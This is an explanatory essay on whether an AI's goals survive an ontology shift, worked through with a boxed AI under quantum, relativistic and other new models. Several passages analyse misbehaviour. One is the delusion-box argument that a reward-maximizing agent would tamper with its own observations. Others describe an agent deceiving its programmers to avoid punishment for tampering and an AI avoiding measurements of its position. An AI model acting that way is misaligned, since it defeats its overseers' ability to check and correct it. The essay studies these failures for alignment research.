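# Do an AI's goals survive a change in its model of the world?

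## What it means for a world model to change beneath a goal

An ontological crisis arises when an agent adopts a new description of the world in which the terms of its goal have no clear counterpart. This could happen to an AI that keeps learning, because it may come to describe the world quite differently from the people who gave it its goal. The AI safety researcher Kaj Sotala gives an example in *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* (2015). Trainers use examples to teach an AI to stay in a box. They think of the box in terms of classical physics, with walls, an inside, and an AI that is in one place at a time. Then the AI learns quantum mechanics, in which, as Sotala tells it, location is no longer fundamental or well-defined. The trainers still want the AI to stay in the box, but it is unclear which states of the world, in the new description, count as the AI being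 inside it.

The boxed AI is an *agent*, something that acts to achieve a goal. It chooses its actions using a *world model*, which predicts what it will observe and what its actions will lead to (for example, that if it pushes the door, the camera will show the corridor). Every world model describes the world as containing certain kinds of objects, states and properties, which make up its *ontology*. The AI starts with an ontology of solid bodies in definite positions and ends with one of quantum states. Replacing an ontology in this way is an *ontology shift*. Extending one is also an ontology shift, as when the AI keeps the bodies and adds whatever they consist of. A *concept* is an internal category that the agent uses to group situations or objects. For example, the concept "inside the box" groups situations where the AI is in the left corner with situations where it is beside the door.

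Designers can turn that concept into a goal in two ways. They can write a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to each possible state or history of the world, and the agent tries to make that number large. For example, the rule might assign 1 to states where the AI is in the box and 0 to the rest. Or they can train the agent with *reward*, a signal it receives when it does what they want. Sotala's AI acquired its goal by training, so it ends up with a concept associated with reward, but a trained agent does not necessarily pursue the reward itself.

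Reward also differs from *value*, the total future reward an agent expects from a state, with later reward discounted. Suppose each step in the box brings a reward of 1, each step outside brings 0, and the AI multiplies reward by 0.9 for every step of delay. Staying in the box for good then has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Standing just outside the door brings no reward, like standing anywhere else outside, but the AI can be back inside one step later, so that state has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, almost as high as being in the box.

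### Two other cases and a short history

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a set temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but in a quantum ontology atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. If the agent adopts a quantum model, its old utility function assigns no utility to the new states until someone translates it. De Blanc proposed a first method for doing this, which he admitted was ad hoc.

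The remaining standard case is the diamond maximizer, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online reference work on AI safety, uses this example because the goal looks precise. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that have covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. Even this definition causes problems if the programmers treated atoms as basic and the agent then discovers nuclear physics. As in the temperature case, someone writes the goal down, whereas the boxed AI has to work out its goal from examples.

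In the Tartu philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), Rao Pärnpuu credits de Blanc with first defining the problem. Much of the later work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute when de Blanc wrote his paper there. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) state the question in general form and call it ontology identification. They ask how, given goals in some ontology and a world model, one can locate the terms of the goals in the model. MIRI's *New report* (January 2015) announced a technical report by Soares on agents that must infer, and act in, a universe larger than themselves.

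Sotala approached the problem through the study of concepts. In a workshop paper, he reviewed evidence that the human brain generates its concepts with a fairly small set of rules, so that an AI with similar rules might learn similar concepts. In *The Problem of Alien Concepts*, published on 17 April 2015, he asked what would follow if such an AI later outgrew the concepts it shared with people. The post about the box appeared two days later. When Pärnpuu surveyed the field a year later, he relied heavily on the Arbital article because there was little else to draw on, and he found the problem "only superficially discussed in the literature".

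### New physics, a new representation, or a new situation

People easily confuse three things that could happen to the boxed AI. It may learn new physics, as in Sotala's story, and conclude that the world is made of different things from those in its old model.

The AI may also keep its physics but find a more efficient way to represent it. For example, it may have stored the coordinates of each of its parts, then notice that it can predict just as well from a few summary quantities, with a fraction of the computation. Its beliefs about what the world consists of stay the same, but a rule that used the coordinates to determine what counts as "inside" is now applied to numbers that mean something else.

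The AI may also meet a situation unlike anything in its training while its world model stays the same. For example, somebody might load the box onto a truck or cut a window in the wall. The AI can describe a truck, but its training didn't cover what the instruction requires when the box is moving. This is not an ontology shift, so an experiment that moves a trained agent to a new environment may not be testing one.

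Existing distinctions divide these events in different ways. Pärnpuu separates changes of granularity, in which the model becomes more or less detailed, from changes of context, in which the level of detail stays the same but the circumstances require reconsidering a category. This distinction sets the truck apart from the other examples. A technical tutorial on LessWrong, a discussion site, separates new physics from new representation. It contrasts the difficulty of tying a goal to an unknown territory (what is a diamond, fundamentally?) with that of tying it to an unknown map (where in the AI's model is the diamond?).

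An agent's way of representing the world is likely to change before its physics does. The Arbital article argues that a realistic agent, with limited computing power, would not model the world atom by atom. It would use a map with several levels, and think about wings when it does aerodynamics, atoms when it does chemistry and nuclei when it does nuclear engineering. Such an agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds much earlier than it finds that diamonds consist of something different, so designers would face ontology identification long before the agent discovers any new physics. The article gives no measurements for this, but it is a reasonable guess, because an agent has limited computing power from the start and would need experiments to discover new physics.

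The tutorial gives the example of a programmer who holds up graphite, buckytubes and a diamond to the AI's webcam and learns which parts of its model represent carbon by noting which ones respond. The AI then revises its representation to save computation, and the programmer no longer knows which parts represent carbon. A programmer could find the representation of the box in the same way, by noting which parts respond while the AI is inside the box, and could lose track of it after a similar revision.

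A commenter under the Arbital article objected that the problem comes from the toy example. A diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition straight into the AI's model, an approach the commenter considered a dead end anyway. The commenter argued that whatever mechanism first taught the agent what a word refers to could teach it again under the new theory, or, more likely, that the agent's beliefs about the referent would adjust along with its beliefs about physics. The commenter did grant that it is hard to get an agent to care about things in the real world. The objection seems right for hand-written rules. It doesn't settle the question for an AI that learned "inside the box" from examples, because relearning a concept in new terms need not yield the concept the agent had before. Pärnpuu thought in 2016 that the problem did not yet matter in practice, since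 programmers either fixed the representation by design or kept control of the training. He expected that to change once an agent's learning became too unpredictable for its developers to plan for.

### Goals over sensory input

AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, avoids this problem. It considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its observations and rewards, and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over the hypotheses that fit its experience so far. Hutter's survey *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as more a formal definition than an algorithm, since a computer could at best approach its choices in the limit.

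AIXI's goal is defined in terms of its input. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) writes the agent's input at time *t* as a pair, an observation *o<sub>t</sub>* and a reward *r<sub>t</sub>* between 0 and 1, and the agent maximizes a sum of these rewards. Hypotheses that have nothing else in common all predict the reward. De Blanc makes the more general point that the set of possible input sequences is one aspect of an agent's ontology that does not change. If the trainers sent an AIXI a reward of 1 whenever they saw it in the box, no discovery about location could leave its goal undefined.

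The immunity has limits. De Blanc treats the agent's set of possible inputs as fixed and lists the replacement of its sensors as an open question. *Quantum AIXI* also points out that AIXI itself makes classical assumptions, such as a single objective history of what the agent has done and seen.

De Blanc rejects the approach for a different reason. People who build an agent care about the changes it makes to its environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. He would rather put the information in the utility function than in an external system that the agent may try to manipulate. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with AIXI's weights, but this guarantee only concerns collecting the signal. An AIXI in a box has no reason to prefer the box to some other way of keeping the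 reward at 1.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Bill Hibbard, 2011) sets out an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about a "delusion box", a device with which an agent can alter its own observations before they reach it. Let *p* be the agent's probability that such a device exists, and *r* the average reward, below 1, that it expects without it. An agent that opts for the device expects at least *p*, because the device, if it exists, delivers a constant reward of 1. An agent that declines expects at most *rp* + (1 − *p*). Opting for the device is therefore sure to have the higher expected reward once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). With *r* = 0.8, that threshold is about 0.83, and the agent can bring *p* arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, though they are written formally. Soares and Fallenstein expect that punishing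 an agent for tampering with its reward would only give it a reason to deceive its programmers until they could no longer stop it.

So a goal over sensory input survives every ontology shift, but only because it was never about the box. To avoid self-delusion, Hibbard proposed computing utility from the environment model that the agent learns, and he showed that this works in two simple examples. But the agent's goal is then about the world, which exposes it to ontology shifts again. Hibbard acknowledged that designers must describe the things they care about before they know what the learned model will look like. Their descriptions may match nothing in it, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching.

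### What would count as survival

Whether a goal survives depends on what one means by survival, and people who write about the problem use different standards, often without comment.

One standard is that the agent gives *the same verdicts on old cases*, so that whatever it used to classify as inside the box it still classifies as inside, and likewise for outside. This suits a learned goal, since the old cases are all that the training supplied. Pärnpuu asks instead for *the same effect on the world*, so that a change in the agent's ontology does not change what its goal accomplishes. A summary of the ontology identification article on LessWrong likewise requires the agent to optimize "the same external facts" as its representation changes. The third standard is *a result that the designers would endorse* if they understood the new model. De Blanc in effect used this standard to test his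 method on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor with four places, and then discovers that there are five. He judged the translated goal by whether it sent the agent to the place that intuition suggests.

In the box example, an AI can easily keep its old verdicts about what counts as inside and still end up somewhere different. Suppose the new theory describes states that the classical model could not, such as one where the AI is neither simply inside the wall nor simply outside it. Whether a machine could ever get into such a state is a separate question. No training example covers it, so an AI that counts such states as inside keeps all its old verdicts, but may go somewhere the old goal would never have taken it. An AI can also change a verdict and stay where it was. Perhaps the trainers once let it put an arm through a hatch, so it learned to count this as inside,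 but its new concept draws the line at the wall. The AI now counts this as outside, but its position doesn't change if it never had any use for the hatch.

Endorsement can fail when both of the other standards are met. The trainers presumably wanted the box because they thought its walls would keep the AI from affecting anything outside. If the new physics includes an influence that passes through walls, the AI can stay inside and use that influence to affect things beyond them. Once the trainers understood this, they would want shielding or would switch the AI off. They might also build a second box designed for the new physics, and be glad if the AI's goal shifted to that box when the AI was moved there, even though the AI would then be in a different place and would count the old box as outside.

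A designer can easily check the old verdicts by running the training examples again. Endorsement is harder to check because it depends on what people would think after learning physics that perhaps only the AI knows at the time.

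## "Stay in the box" in classical and in quantum physics

In classical physics, the trainers' instruction has an exact meaning once someone decides which particles belong to the AI, a decision that is needed because any machine sheds a little dust. Each of the AI's *N* particles has one position at each moment, specified by three numbers (for example, its distances from two walls of the room and from the floor). The AI stays in the box if every particle's position lies in *B*, the region inside the box, at all times. Histories in which this holds get a utility of 1, and all others get 0.

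Quantum mechanics has no such list of positions. It describes a particle by a *wavefunction*, written *ψ*, which assigns a complex number to every point in space. A complex number is like an arrow with a length and a direction, and only the length matters for probabilities. Squaring the length at each point gives a probability density. Adding this up over the region *B* gives the probability that someone who looks for the particle will find it in the box:

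*P*(*B*) = ∫<sub>*B*</sub> |*ψ*(*r*)|² d³*r*

Physicists call this the Born rule. Over the whole of space, the probabilities add up to 1.

The sum of two possible wavefunctions, once rescaled, is also a possible wavefunction. The philosopher Peter Lewis uses this in *Collapse Theories* to show where the problem with location starts. Suppose a particle's wavefunction is the sum, in equal shares, of one that lies wholly inside the box and one that lies wholly outside. If a particle is in a region only when its whole wavefunction lies there, this particle is neither inside the box nor outside it. Yet anyone who measures its position will find it inside half the time and outside half the time.

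An AI has one wavefunction for all its particles together. The physics blog Of Particular Significance (2025) explains this with a projectile and a ball that move along a line. Their joint wavefunction gives a probability for each arrangement (a pair of positions *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>). For the AI, *P*(*B*) is the total probability of the arrangements in which all *N* particles are in the box.

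In the classical model, the AI is either in the box or not at each moment, whereas the quantum model gives a probability *P*(*B*), between 0 and 1, of finding it there. Unless the AI keeps reasoning classically about its location, it needs some way to turn this probability into a goal, much as someone who discovers a third dimension must decide whether a rectangle on the ground has a roof. It could require *P*(*B*) to be exactly 1, require it to be within a small tolerance of 1, try to make it as large as possible, or require only that every measurement of its position finds it inside. Each is a natural reading of "stay in the box", but they lead to different behavior.

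### Requiring certainty

A real wall has a finite height, in the sense that a particle with enough energy could cross it. A classical particle with less energy than that turns back at the surface. A quantum particle's wavefunction continues into the wall and shrinks with depth. At a depth *x*, the probability density is proportional to

e<sup>−2*κx*</sup>, where *κ* = √(2*m*Δ*E*) / *ħ*.

Here *m* is the particle's mass, Δ*E* is how far its energy is below the top of the wall, and *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For an electron 1 electronvolt (eV) below the top, a typical amount of energy in chemistry, 2*κ* is about 10.25 per nanometre. The density therefore falls by a factor of about 28,000 for each nanometre of wall. It never reaches zero unless the wall is infinitely high.

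The effect is large for a small box. An electron that moves along a line in a box 1 nanometre wide, with thick walls about 1.2 eV high, has a lowest-energy state about 1 eV below the top of the walls. In that state, a measurement would have about a 5% probability of finding the electron in the walls. If the trainers redefine *B* to include the first nanometre of wall on each side, the probability of finding the electron outside *B* drops to roughly two in a million, but it is still not zero.

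Preparing the wavefunction more carefully would not fix this. *P*(*B*) could be 1 for an instant, but *Instantaneous Spreading and Einstein Causality in Quantum Theory* (1998) states that a free particle's wavefunction that starts out in a finite volume immediately spreads to infinity. *Losing Your Marbles in Wavefunction Collapse Theories* (Clifton and Monton, 1999) gives the corresponding result for closed systems of many particles, whose wavefunctions can lie within a bounded region only at isolated instants. The parts of a wavefunction that lie far away are called its *tails*. A table's wavefunction has tails too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collapse Theories* points out that by the usual rules a measurement could find the table kilometres away, with an extremely small probability, but that physicists have never thought this a reason to deny that the table is where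 it seems to be.

An AI that requires certainty therefore has a goal it can't achieve. Every history scores 0 whatever the AI does, so the goal gives it no reason to prefer one action to another. This reading also contradicts the trainers' labels, because *P*(*B*) was below 1 in every example they labeled as inside. An AI that treated those labels as evidence of what the instruction meant would have good reason to reject this reading.

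For a large object, the failure matters only in principle. A one-gram object, treated as a single particle at its center of mass, has about 10<sup>27</sup> times the mass of the electron. The exponent grows with the square root of the mass, so with the same energy gap of 1 eV it is about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> times larger. The density then falls, per nanometre of wall, by a factor with about 150 trillion digits.

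### Allowing a tolerance

The obvious repair is to count the AI as inside if *P*(*B*) is close enough to 1. Philosophers of physics have examined this kind of rule in detail because some theories of quantum measurement need one. In the best known of these, which Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber proposed in 1986, wavefunctions collapse at random, whether or not anyone measures anything. A collapse multiplies the wavefunction by a narrow bell curve, which concentrates it around one point. By Lewis's figures, this happens to a single particle about once in 100 million years, but a solid object with 10<sup>23</sup> particles undergoes about ten million collapses per second, and a single collapse gives the whole object a location. However, the bell curve has tails, so a little of the wavefunction always remains elsewhere.

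Albert and Loewer's *Tails of Schroedinger's Cat* (1996) gives such an object a location by counting a particle as in a region if and only if at least a share 1 − *p* of its squared wavefunction lies there. The tolerance *p* must be above 0 to allow for tails, and below one half so that a particle can't be in two separate places at once. With *p* = 0.01, for example, the AI is in the box if *P*(*B*) is at least 0.99. This rule restores the classical answers for anything the trainers could have put in a box by hand.

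It also has odd consequences, some of which Albert and Loewer list themselves. For example, a particle can be in each of two overlapping regions without being in their overlap. Suppose the trainers tell the AI to stay in the box and to stay left of a line that runs through the box. The probability of finding the AI is 0.988 in the part of the box left of the line, 0.006 in the part of the box right of the line, and 0.006 outside the box but left of the line. The AI then counts as in the box (0.994) and as left of the line (0.994), but not as in the part of the box left of the line (0.988).

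The AI could also never discover the value of *p*. Albert and Loewer show that no experiment could measure it, because *p* appears nowhere in the laws that determine how the wavefunction changes. They conclude that there is no fact about which value is correct, and that talk about where particles are is vague, as talk about tables and chairs already was in classical physics. This fits the more general claim in Muthukrishnan's *Physics and Vagueness* (2024) that vagueness arises in physics when a model breaks down. People can use vague words, but an agent that computes utilities by this rule needs an exact value of *p*.

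### The counting anomaly

In 1997, Lewis argued that the tolerance rule has a stranger consequence, which philosophers call the *counting anomaly*. Clifton and Monton set out his argument step by step. Suppose there are *n* marbles that do not interact, each in a state that lies almost wholly inside a box. The rule implies that marble 1 is in the box, that marble 2 is in the box, and so on to marble *n*. But the probability of finding all of them inside is the product of the separate probabilities, which is close to zero if *n* is large enough. The same rule, applied to the whole collection, then implies that the marbles are not all in the box.

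Suppose the AI consists of separate parts, each of which is inside the box with probability 0.999, and the threshold for counting as inside is 0.99. Ten parts together count as inside, since 0.999<sup>10</sup> is 0.990, but eleven do not, since 0.999<sup>11</sup> is 0.989. With a thousand parts, the probability that all of them are inside is 0.37, so a measurement would more likely than not find at least one part outside, even though each part on its own counts as inside.

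This depends on the parts being independent. Lewis explains that the forces between the particles in a solid object keep them together, so the wavefunction is large only for arrangements where they are close together. If a thousand parts can only be inside together or outside together, and each is inside with probability 0.999, then all of them are inside with probability 0.999. The anomaly would therefore affect an AI with many loose components more than one made as a single block.

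Clifton and Monton find fault with two simple ways to avoid the contradiction. The first is to use a stricter threshold for the parts than for the whole. For a thousand parts to be jointly inside with probability 0.99, each must be inside with probability of about 0.99999, so the parts in the example would now count as outside. As the number of parts grows, the threshold for each approaches 1, and the rule again becomes a demand for certainty. The second is to apply the rule only to the parts, and to count the whole as inside whenever every part is. An AI of a thousand parts would then count as in the box even when the chance of finding all of it there was only 0.37, which trainers who wanted it in the box would be unlikely to accept.

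Physicists and philosophers disagreed about how much the anomaly matters. Ghirardi and Bassi replied that random collapses would remove Lewis's state within a split second. They calculated that even if all the mass in the universe were turned into one-gram marbles, the marbles would almost certainly all be found in the box. Clifton and Monton accepted the calculation but rejected the conclusion, because the problem would return in a larger universe or with single particles in place of marbles. Collapses don't solve the problem either, since they leave tails.

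Clifton and Monton's own defense was that nobody could ever observe the failure. To catch it, someone would have to check each marble, count the collection as a whole, and find that the results disagree. But counting is a physical process that links the marbles to the counting device, and the combined system rapidly collapses into a state where the count matches the individual records. If the count comes to *n* − 1, one of the records will show a marble outside. They therefore suggested treating the tolerance as a convention for translating talk about particles into talk about wavefunctions, calling it, in the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's words, "a rule which we use to simplify our language".

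This defense seems sound for physicists, but it is less useful for an AI. An agent evaluates its plans by applying its utility function to the states it predicts, before anyone has counted anything. An agent whose utility function applies the threshold to each part can therefore choose a different plan from one whose function applies it to the whole AI, even if no later count could reveal an inconsistency.

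In *More about Dynamical Reduction*, Bassi and Ghirardi argued that Clifton and Monton had misinterpreted the theory. On their preferred interpretation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also defends, the theory describes how mass is spread through space, not the probabilities of finding things. After the collapses, the portion of a one-kilogram sphere's mass lying more than 10<sup>−5</sup> centimetres beyond its surface is about one part in 10 to the power 10<sup>15</sup> of a proton's mass. Lewis's *Four strategies for dealing with the counting anomaly in spontaneous collapse theories* (2003) called the replies by Bassi and Ghirardi, by Clifton and Monton, and by the philosopher Roman Frigg ingenious but unsuccessful. He still held that arithmetic applies to large objects only approximately. In his later survey, however, Lewis grants that the anomaly does not arise if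 objects consist of mass density.

An AI could also adopt this approach and count itself as inside the box if at least 99% of its mass is there. A thousand equal parts, each with 99.9% of its mass inside, would then pass the test together, as would any other number of such parts. But the rule would also accept a 100-gram AI with a half-gram component lying in the corridor. The rule avoids the anomaly by averaging over the parts, but the trainers' instruction applied to every part.

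### Making the probability as large as possible

An AI that maximizes *P*(*B*) needs no tolerance. A reader who commented on Sotala's discussion of the box pointed out that the AI would move to the middle of the box and cool down. In the middle, the AI is as far as possible from every wall. Cooling helps because a system with less energy is further below the top of the walls, so its wavefunction falls off more steeply inside them. The electron in the 1-nanometre box has only two states in which it stays trapped, and the probability of finding it in the walls is 5% in the lower-energy state and about 23% in the higher one.

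The old goal had no such effect, because in the classical model every position inside the box was equally good and the AI could work wherever it liked. Maximizing *P*(*B*) makes some positions better than others, and an AI with no other goal would give up any amount of useful work, which produces heat, for a tiny gain in probability. How bad this is depends on the rest of the utility function. If the AI weighs staying in the box against other aims, the tails of a one-gram object are far too small to outweigh any of them, but if staying in the box takes absolute priority, the AI will choose its actions to reduce those tails. The commenter thought the problem was mostly theoretical, and that in practice someone could define the goal so that the AI was safely inside and could still function.

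An agent behaves this way because it maximizes a probability, whether the uncertainty comes from quantum mechanics or another source. A classical AI that knew its position only to the nearest millimetre would also have to assign a probability to being inside the box, and if it maximized expected utility, it would also move away from the walls.

Bohm's version of quantum mechanics makes the standard predictions, but in it particles have definite positions at all times, and the wavefunction guides their motion. As Albert and Loewer note, this avoids the extra vagueness about location. An AI that adopted Bohm's theory could therefore keep its classical goal word for word. Whether location stops being well-defined, as it does in Sotala's story, thus depends on which version of quantum mechanics the AI comes to believe. But the AI would not know the exact positions of its particles. At any moment,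 its probability that they were all in the box would be *P*(*B*), and with a utility of 1 for inside and 0 for outside, its expected utility would also be *P*(*B*). It would go to the middle of the box and cool down, just as if it had lost its classical goal and chosen to maximize *P*(*B*) instead.

### Passing every measurement

The AI could also require only that every measurement of its position finds it inside the box, regardless of what happens between measurements. An advantage is that measurements have definite results, whatever one thinks about wavefunctions. But if nobody measures its position, the requirement is met automatically, so the AI loses nothing by being outside the box during that time.

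More frequent checks make the requirement harder to satisfy. If each of a thousand independent measurements finds the AI inside with probability 0.999, the chance that all of them do is 0.37, the same figure as for the thousand parts. The trainers would see frequent checks as a way to enforce the instruction, but an AI that wanted to pass every check would do better with fewer of them.

One could try to close the gap by requiring that any measurement *would* find the AI inside the box if someone made it. This requirement is again about *P*(*B*), and it doesn't specify whether "would" means with certainty, with high probability or with the highest possible probability.

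The word "measurement" is unclear. Clifton and Monton consider it too ambiguous to be a basic term in a fundamental theory, and Lewis points out that measuring devices consist of particles like everything else. If only the trainers' instruments count as measuring devices, the AI's goal is about the readings on those instruments, and it has the same weakness as a goal over sensory input. If any interaction that leaves a trace of the AI's position counts as a measurement, air and light measure a large object all the time, and the requirement is no longer empty.

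### Decoherence and ordinary objects

This constant contact with air and light also explains why classical physics works so well for large objects. Suppose an AI's wavefunction is the sum of two parts, one with the AI on the left side of the box and one with it on the right. To show that both parts are present, a physicist would have to make them overlap and *interfere*, so that they reinforce each other in some places and cancel out in others. But an air molecule bounces off an AI on the left differently from an AI on the right, so the molecule's later path depends on where the AI is. According to Lewis, the interference experiment fails if even one outside particle becomes correlated with one part and not the other. Physicists call this loss of interference *decoherence*.

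After decoherence, the two parts no longer affect each other in any way that is detectable in practice. The AI can treat "left" and "right" as ordinary alternatives with ordinary probabilities, as if it had a definite position that it didn't know. Within each alternative, the wavefunction of a heavy object occupies a very small region and moves almost exactly as a classical object would. Small systems are much easier to isolate. In a 2012 experiment that Lewis cites, physicists observed interference with an organic molecule of fewer than 5,000 fundamental particles. It is practically impossible to isolate anything that people would recognize as a computer well enough to observe interference.

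Decoherence provides a very accurate substitute for the old concept of position, which makes the differences between the readings negligible for ordinary objects. When a one-gram object rests in the middle of a closed box, *P*(*B*) is so close to 1 that the object counts as inside whether the tolerance is one in a hundred or one in a trillion. A measurement will find it inside, and moving it or cooling it further would bring no detectable improvement. Only the reading that demands certainty gives a different answer, because the tails keep *P*(*B*) below 1 by an amount too small to observe. Decoherence doesn't remove these tails, choose a tolerance, or explain why people see only one of the alternatives, which theories of collapse and Bohm's theory are meant to explain.

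The readings give different answers for small systems. The electron in its 1-nanometre box, which has a 95% chance of being found between the walls, counts as inside at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.99. The readings also lead to different behaviour when an agent searches hard for the best way to satisfy one of them, because differences too small to measure can still decide which option ranks highest. An AI that maximizes *P*(*B*) ends up cold and idle in the middle of the box, and one that wants to pass every measurement tries to avoid being measured. The trainers' examples would not have shown which reading the AI would adopt, because they all involved large objects and an AI that had no reason to look for such options.

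## Ways in which an old concept can fail to fit

Some concepts carry over to a new model intact. When physicists learned that heat is the motion of molecules, an agent with the goal of keeping a room warm could have replaced "temperature" with "average energy of molecular motion" and kept its goal. Philosophers call a statement that links the terms of two theories in this way a *bridge law*, and Pärnpuu classes ontology shifts that have one as the easiest. The concept of location had several possible replacements in quantum mechanics, but none fitted exactly. A concept can also fail to fit because the new model has an extra dimension, has two quantities where the old model had one, reveals differences within a category, or contains nothing the concept could apply to. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls breakdowns of this general kind *model splintering*.

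### A new dimension

In Sotala's example, an inhabitant of Flatland, a fictional two-dimensional world, has to stay inside a rectangle drawn on the ground. The inhabitant then discovers height. The rectangle's walls might extend upward forever or stop somewhere, with or without a roof, so it is unclear whether someone who floats out over the edge has left the rectangle.

Peter Gärdenfors's theory of *conceptual spaces* makes the difficulty precise. Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist, treats qualities such as temperature, weight and brightness as dimensions, and a concept as a region in the space that they form. Colors, for example, occupy a space with three dimensions (hue, saturation and brightness), and "blue" is a region of that space. The Flatland rectangle is a region *R* of a plane, say the points with *x* between 0 and 4 metres and *y* between 0 and 3 metres. In the new model, the concept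 has to be a region *S* of three-dimensional space. If all the old examples lay on the ground, at height 0, they require only that

(*x*, *y*, 0) is in *S* exactly when (*x*, *y*) is in *R*.

This determines *S* at only one height. An endless column, a room 2.5 metres high, a pyramid and the bare floor all satisfy the condition. In general, a region in *N* dimensions determines only one slice of a region in *N* + 1 dimensions. More examples from that slice don't determine the rest of the region.

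The endless column may seem the natural default, since the old concept never mentioned height. Land law once adopted it, under an old common-law maxim that whoever owned the soil owned everything above it, to the edge of the universe. Aeroplanes made this a practical question. *United States v. Causby* (1946, FindLaw) concerns a family with a chicken farm near an airport in North Carolina. From 1942, military planes came in to land 83 feet above the farm, 18 feet above its highest tree. About 150 frightened chickens died by flying into walls, and the family had to give up the business.

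The US Supreme Court rejected the idea that landowners own an endless column of air, because every transcontinental flight would then expose its operator to countless trespass suits. But it also rejected the government's argument that the family had no claim to air where they had built nothing. The Court held that landowners must control the "immediate reaches" above their land, or they could not build, plant trees or even run fences. Flights therefore take a landowner's property if they are so low and frequent that they directly interfere with the use of the land. Sotala writes that courts and legislatures settled on a limit at some specific height, but in this case the justices expressly declined to say where the immediate reaches end.

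Under the old concept, owning land meant owning the space above it without limit, and the judges rejected that rule. They considered what people need to own land for, and how unlimited ownership of the space above it would burden everyone else. Justice Black, who dissented, thought Congress should decide such questions, since it could change the rules as aviation grew.

### One quantity becomes two

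Suppose an AI that loads spacecraft must never load more than 1,000 kg of mass. In Newton's physics, a body has one mass, which is the same at every speed and which gives its momentum when multiplied by its velocity. In special relativity, no single quantity does both. A body's *rest mass*, *m*<sub>0</sub>, is the same at every speed. Its *relativistic mass* is the one that gives its momentum when multiplied by its velocity, and it grows with the speed *v*:

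*m* = *m*<sub>0</sub> / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. At a millionth of the speed of light, about 300 metres per second, the two differ by 5 parts in 10<sup>13</sup>, or half a microgram for a load of 1,000 kg. At 0.6 of the speed of light, they differ by 25%. A load with a rest mass of 900 kg then has a relativistic mass of 1,125 kg, so it is within the limit on one reading and over it on the other.

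Each reading of "mass" needs a further decision. Relativistic mass depends on who measures the speed, and someone travelling with the load would get 900 kg. Total rest mass depends on whether the load is treated as separate packages or as one system. If two 450 kg packages fly in opposite directions at 0.6 of the speed of light, their rest masses add up to 900 kg, but the rest mass of the pair as one system is 1,125 kg, because the energy of their motion counts towards it.

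The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that there is no fact about which of two quantities Newton's followers meant by "mass". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that their word *partially referred* to both. An AI enforcing a mass limit could base a cautious rule on this idea. It would accept loads within the limit on both readings, reject loads over it on both, and treat the rest as undecided. For anything a person could have weighed in Newton's day, the undecided cases lie within a tiny fraction of a gram of the limit.

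Particle physicists usually use "mass" for rest mass alone, but Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, defends relativistic mass as well, because he takes mass to measure resistance to acceleration, which grows with speed. The two camps can agree on every prediction, so learning more physics would not settle which quantity the AI should limit. That depends on why someone set the limit. Rest mass is the better choice if the aim was to ration metal, but it leaves out the energy of motion, which matters if the aim was to limit the damage in a collision.

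### A category with internal differences

The diamond maximizer's programmers treated atoms as basic and carbon as a single kind of thing. The agent then learns that every carbon nucleus has six protons, but carbon-12 has six neutrons and carbon-14 has eight. Both form the same chemical bonds, but carbon-14 is heavier and radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen within about 5,700 years. The agent has to decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, a question nobody could have asked in the old model.

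The old cases do rule out some answers. About 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons. If the agent counted only carbon-12 atoms bound to four other carbon-12 atoms, it would exclude about 5% of the atoms in an ordinary diamond, all of which the original definition included. But carbon-14 is so rare in natural diamonds that the agent could exclude it and still classify practically all the old cases as before.

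The Arbital article compares this with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. Most of what people meet in daily life is either a typical person or clearly not a person, so they can treat "person" as all or nothing. Once they think of minds as made of parts, they have to consider minds that have only some of those parts. Chimpanzees have empathy and can work out means to an end, but they have smaller frontal cortices than people and no language with nested phrases. Someone could know all this and still not know how much a chimpanzee's interests should count.

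Sometimes it is easy to tell whether an old concept still applies. Pärnpuu points out that two people who burn themselves will have different brain activity, but an agent should still recognize that both are in pain. This case is easy because everyone already agrees that the difference doesn't matter, whereas people don't agree on whether the differences between humans and chimpanzees matter.

### Nothing for the concept to apply to

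Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. Suppose they had built an AI with the goal of keeping the air in a workshop free of phlogiston, and it did this by putting out fires. The AI then learns that fires take oxygen from the air and that phlogiston doesn't exist. The air is free of phlogiston whatever the AI does, so the AI has no reason to put out the next fire. An AI with the opposite goal, to collect as much phlogiston as possible, would be just as indifferent, since every action collects none.

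Pärnpuu calls goals of this kind *warrantless*, and gives the example of a program that must locate his sister when he has no sister. That program should stop, but the workshop AI should not, because its designers presumably cared about fires. Pärnpuu also describes a devout Christian who loses her faith but still wants to help the poor, and so finds a new justification. The workshop AI could do the same only if something besides the word "phlogiston" gave it a reason to prevent fires.

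### Whether a term keeps its reference

Philosophers have long debated whether scientists who change their theory are still talking about the same things. If "carbon" refers to the same stuff before and after the change, then an agent's goal about carbon still has at least something in the new model to be about.

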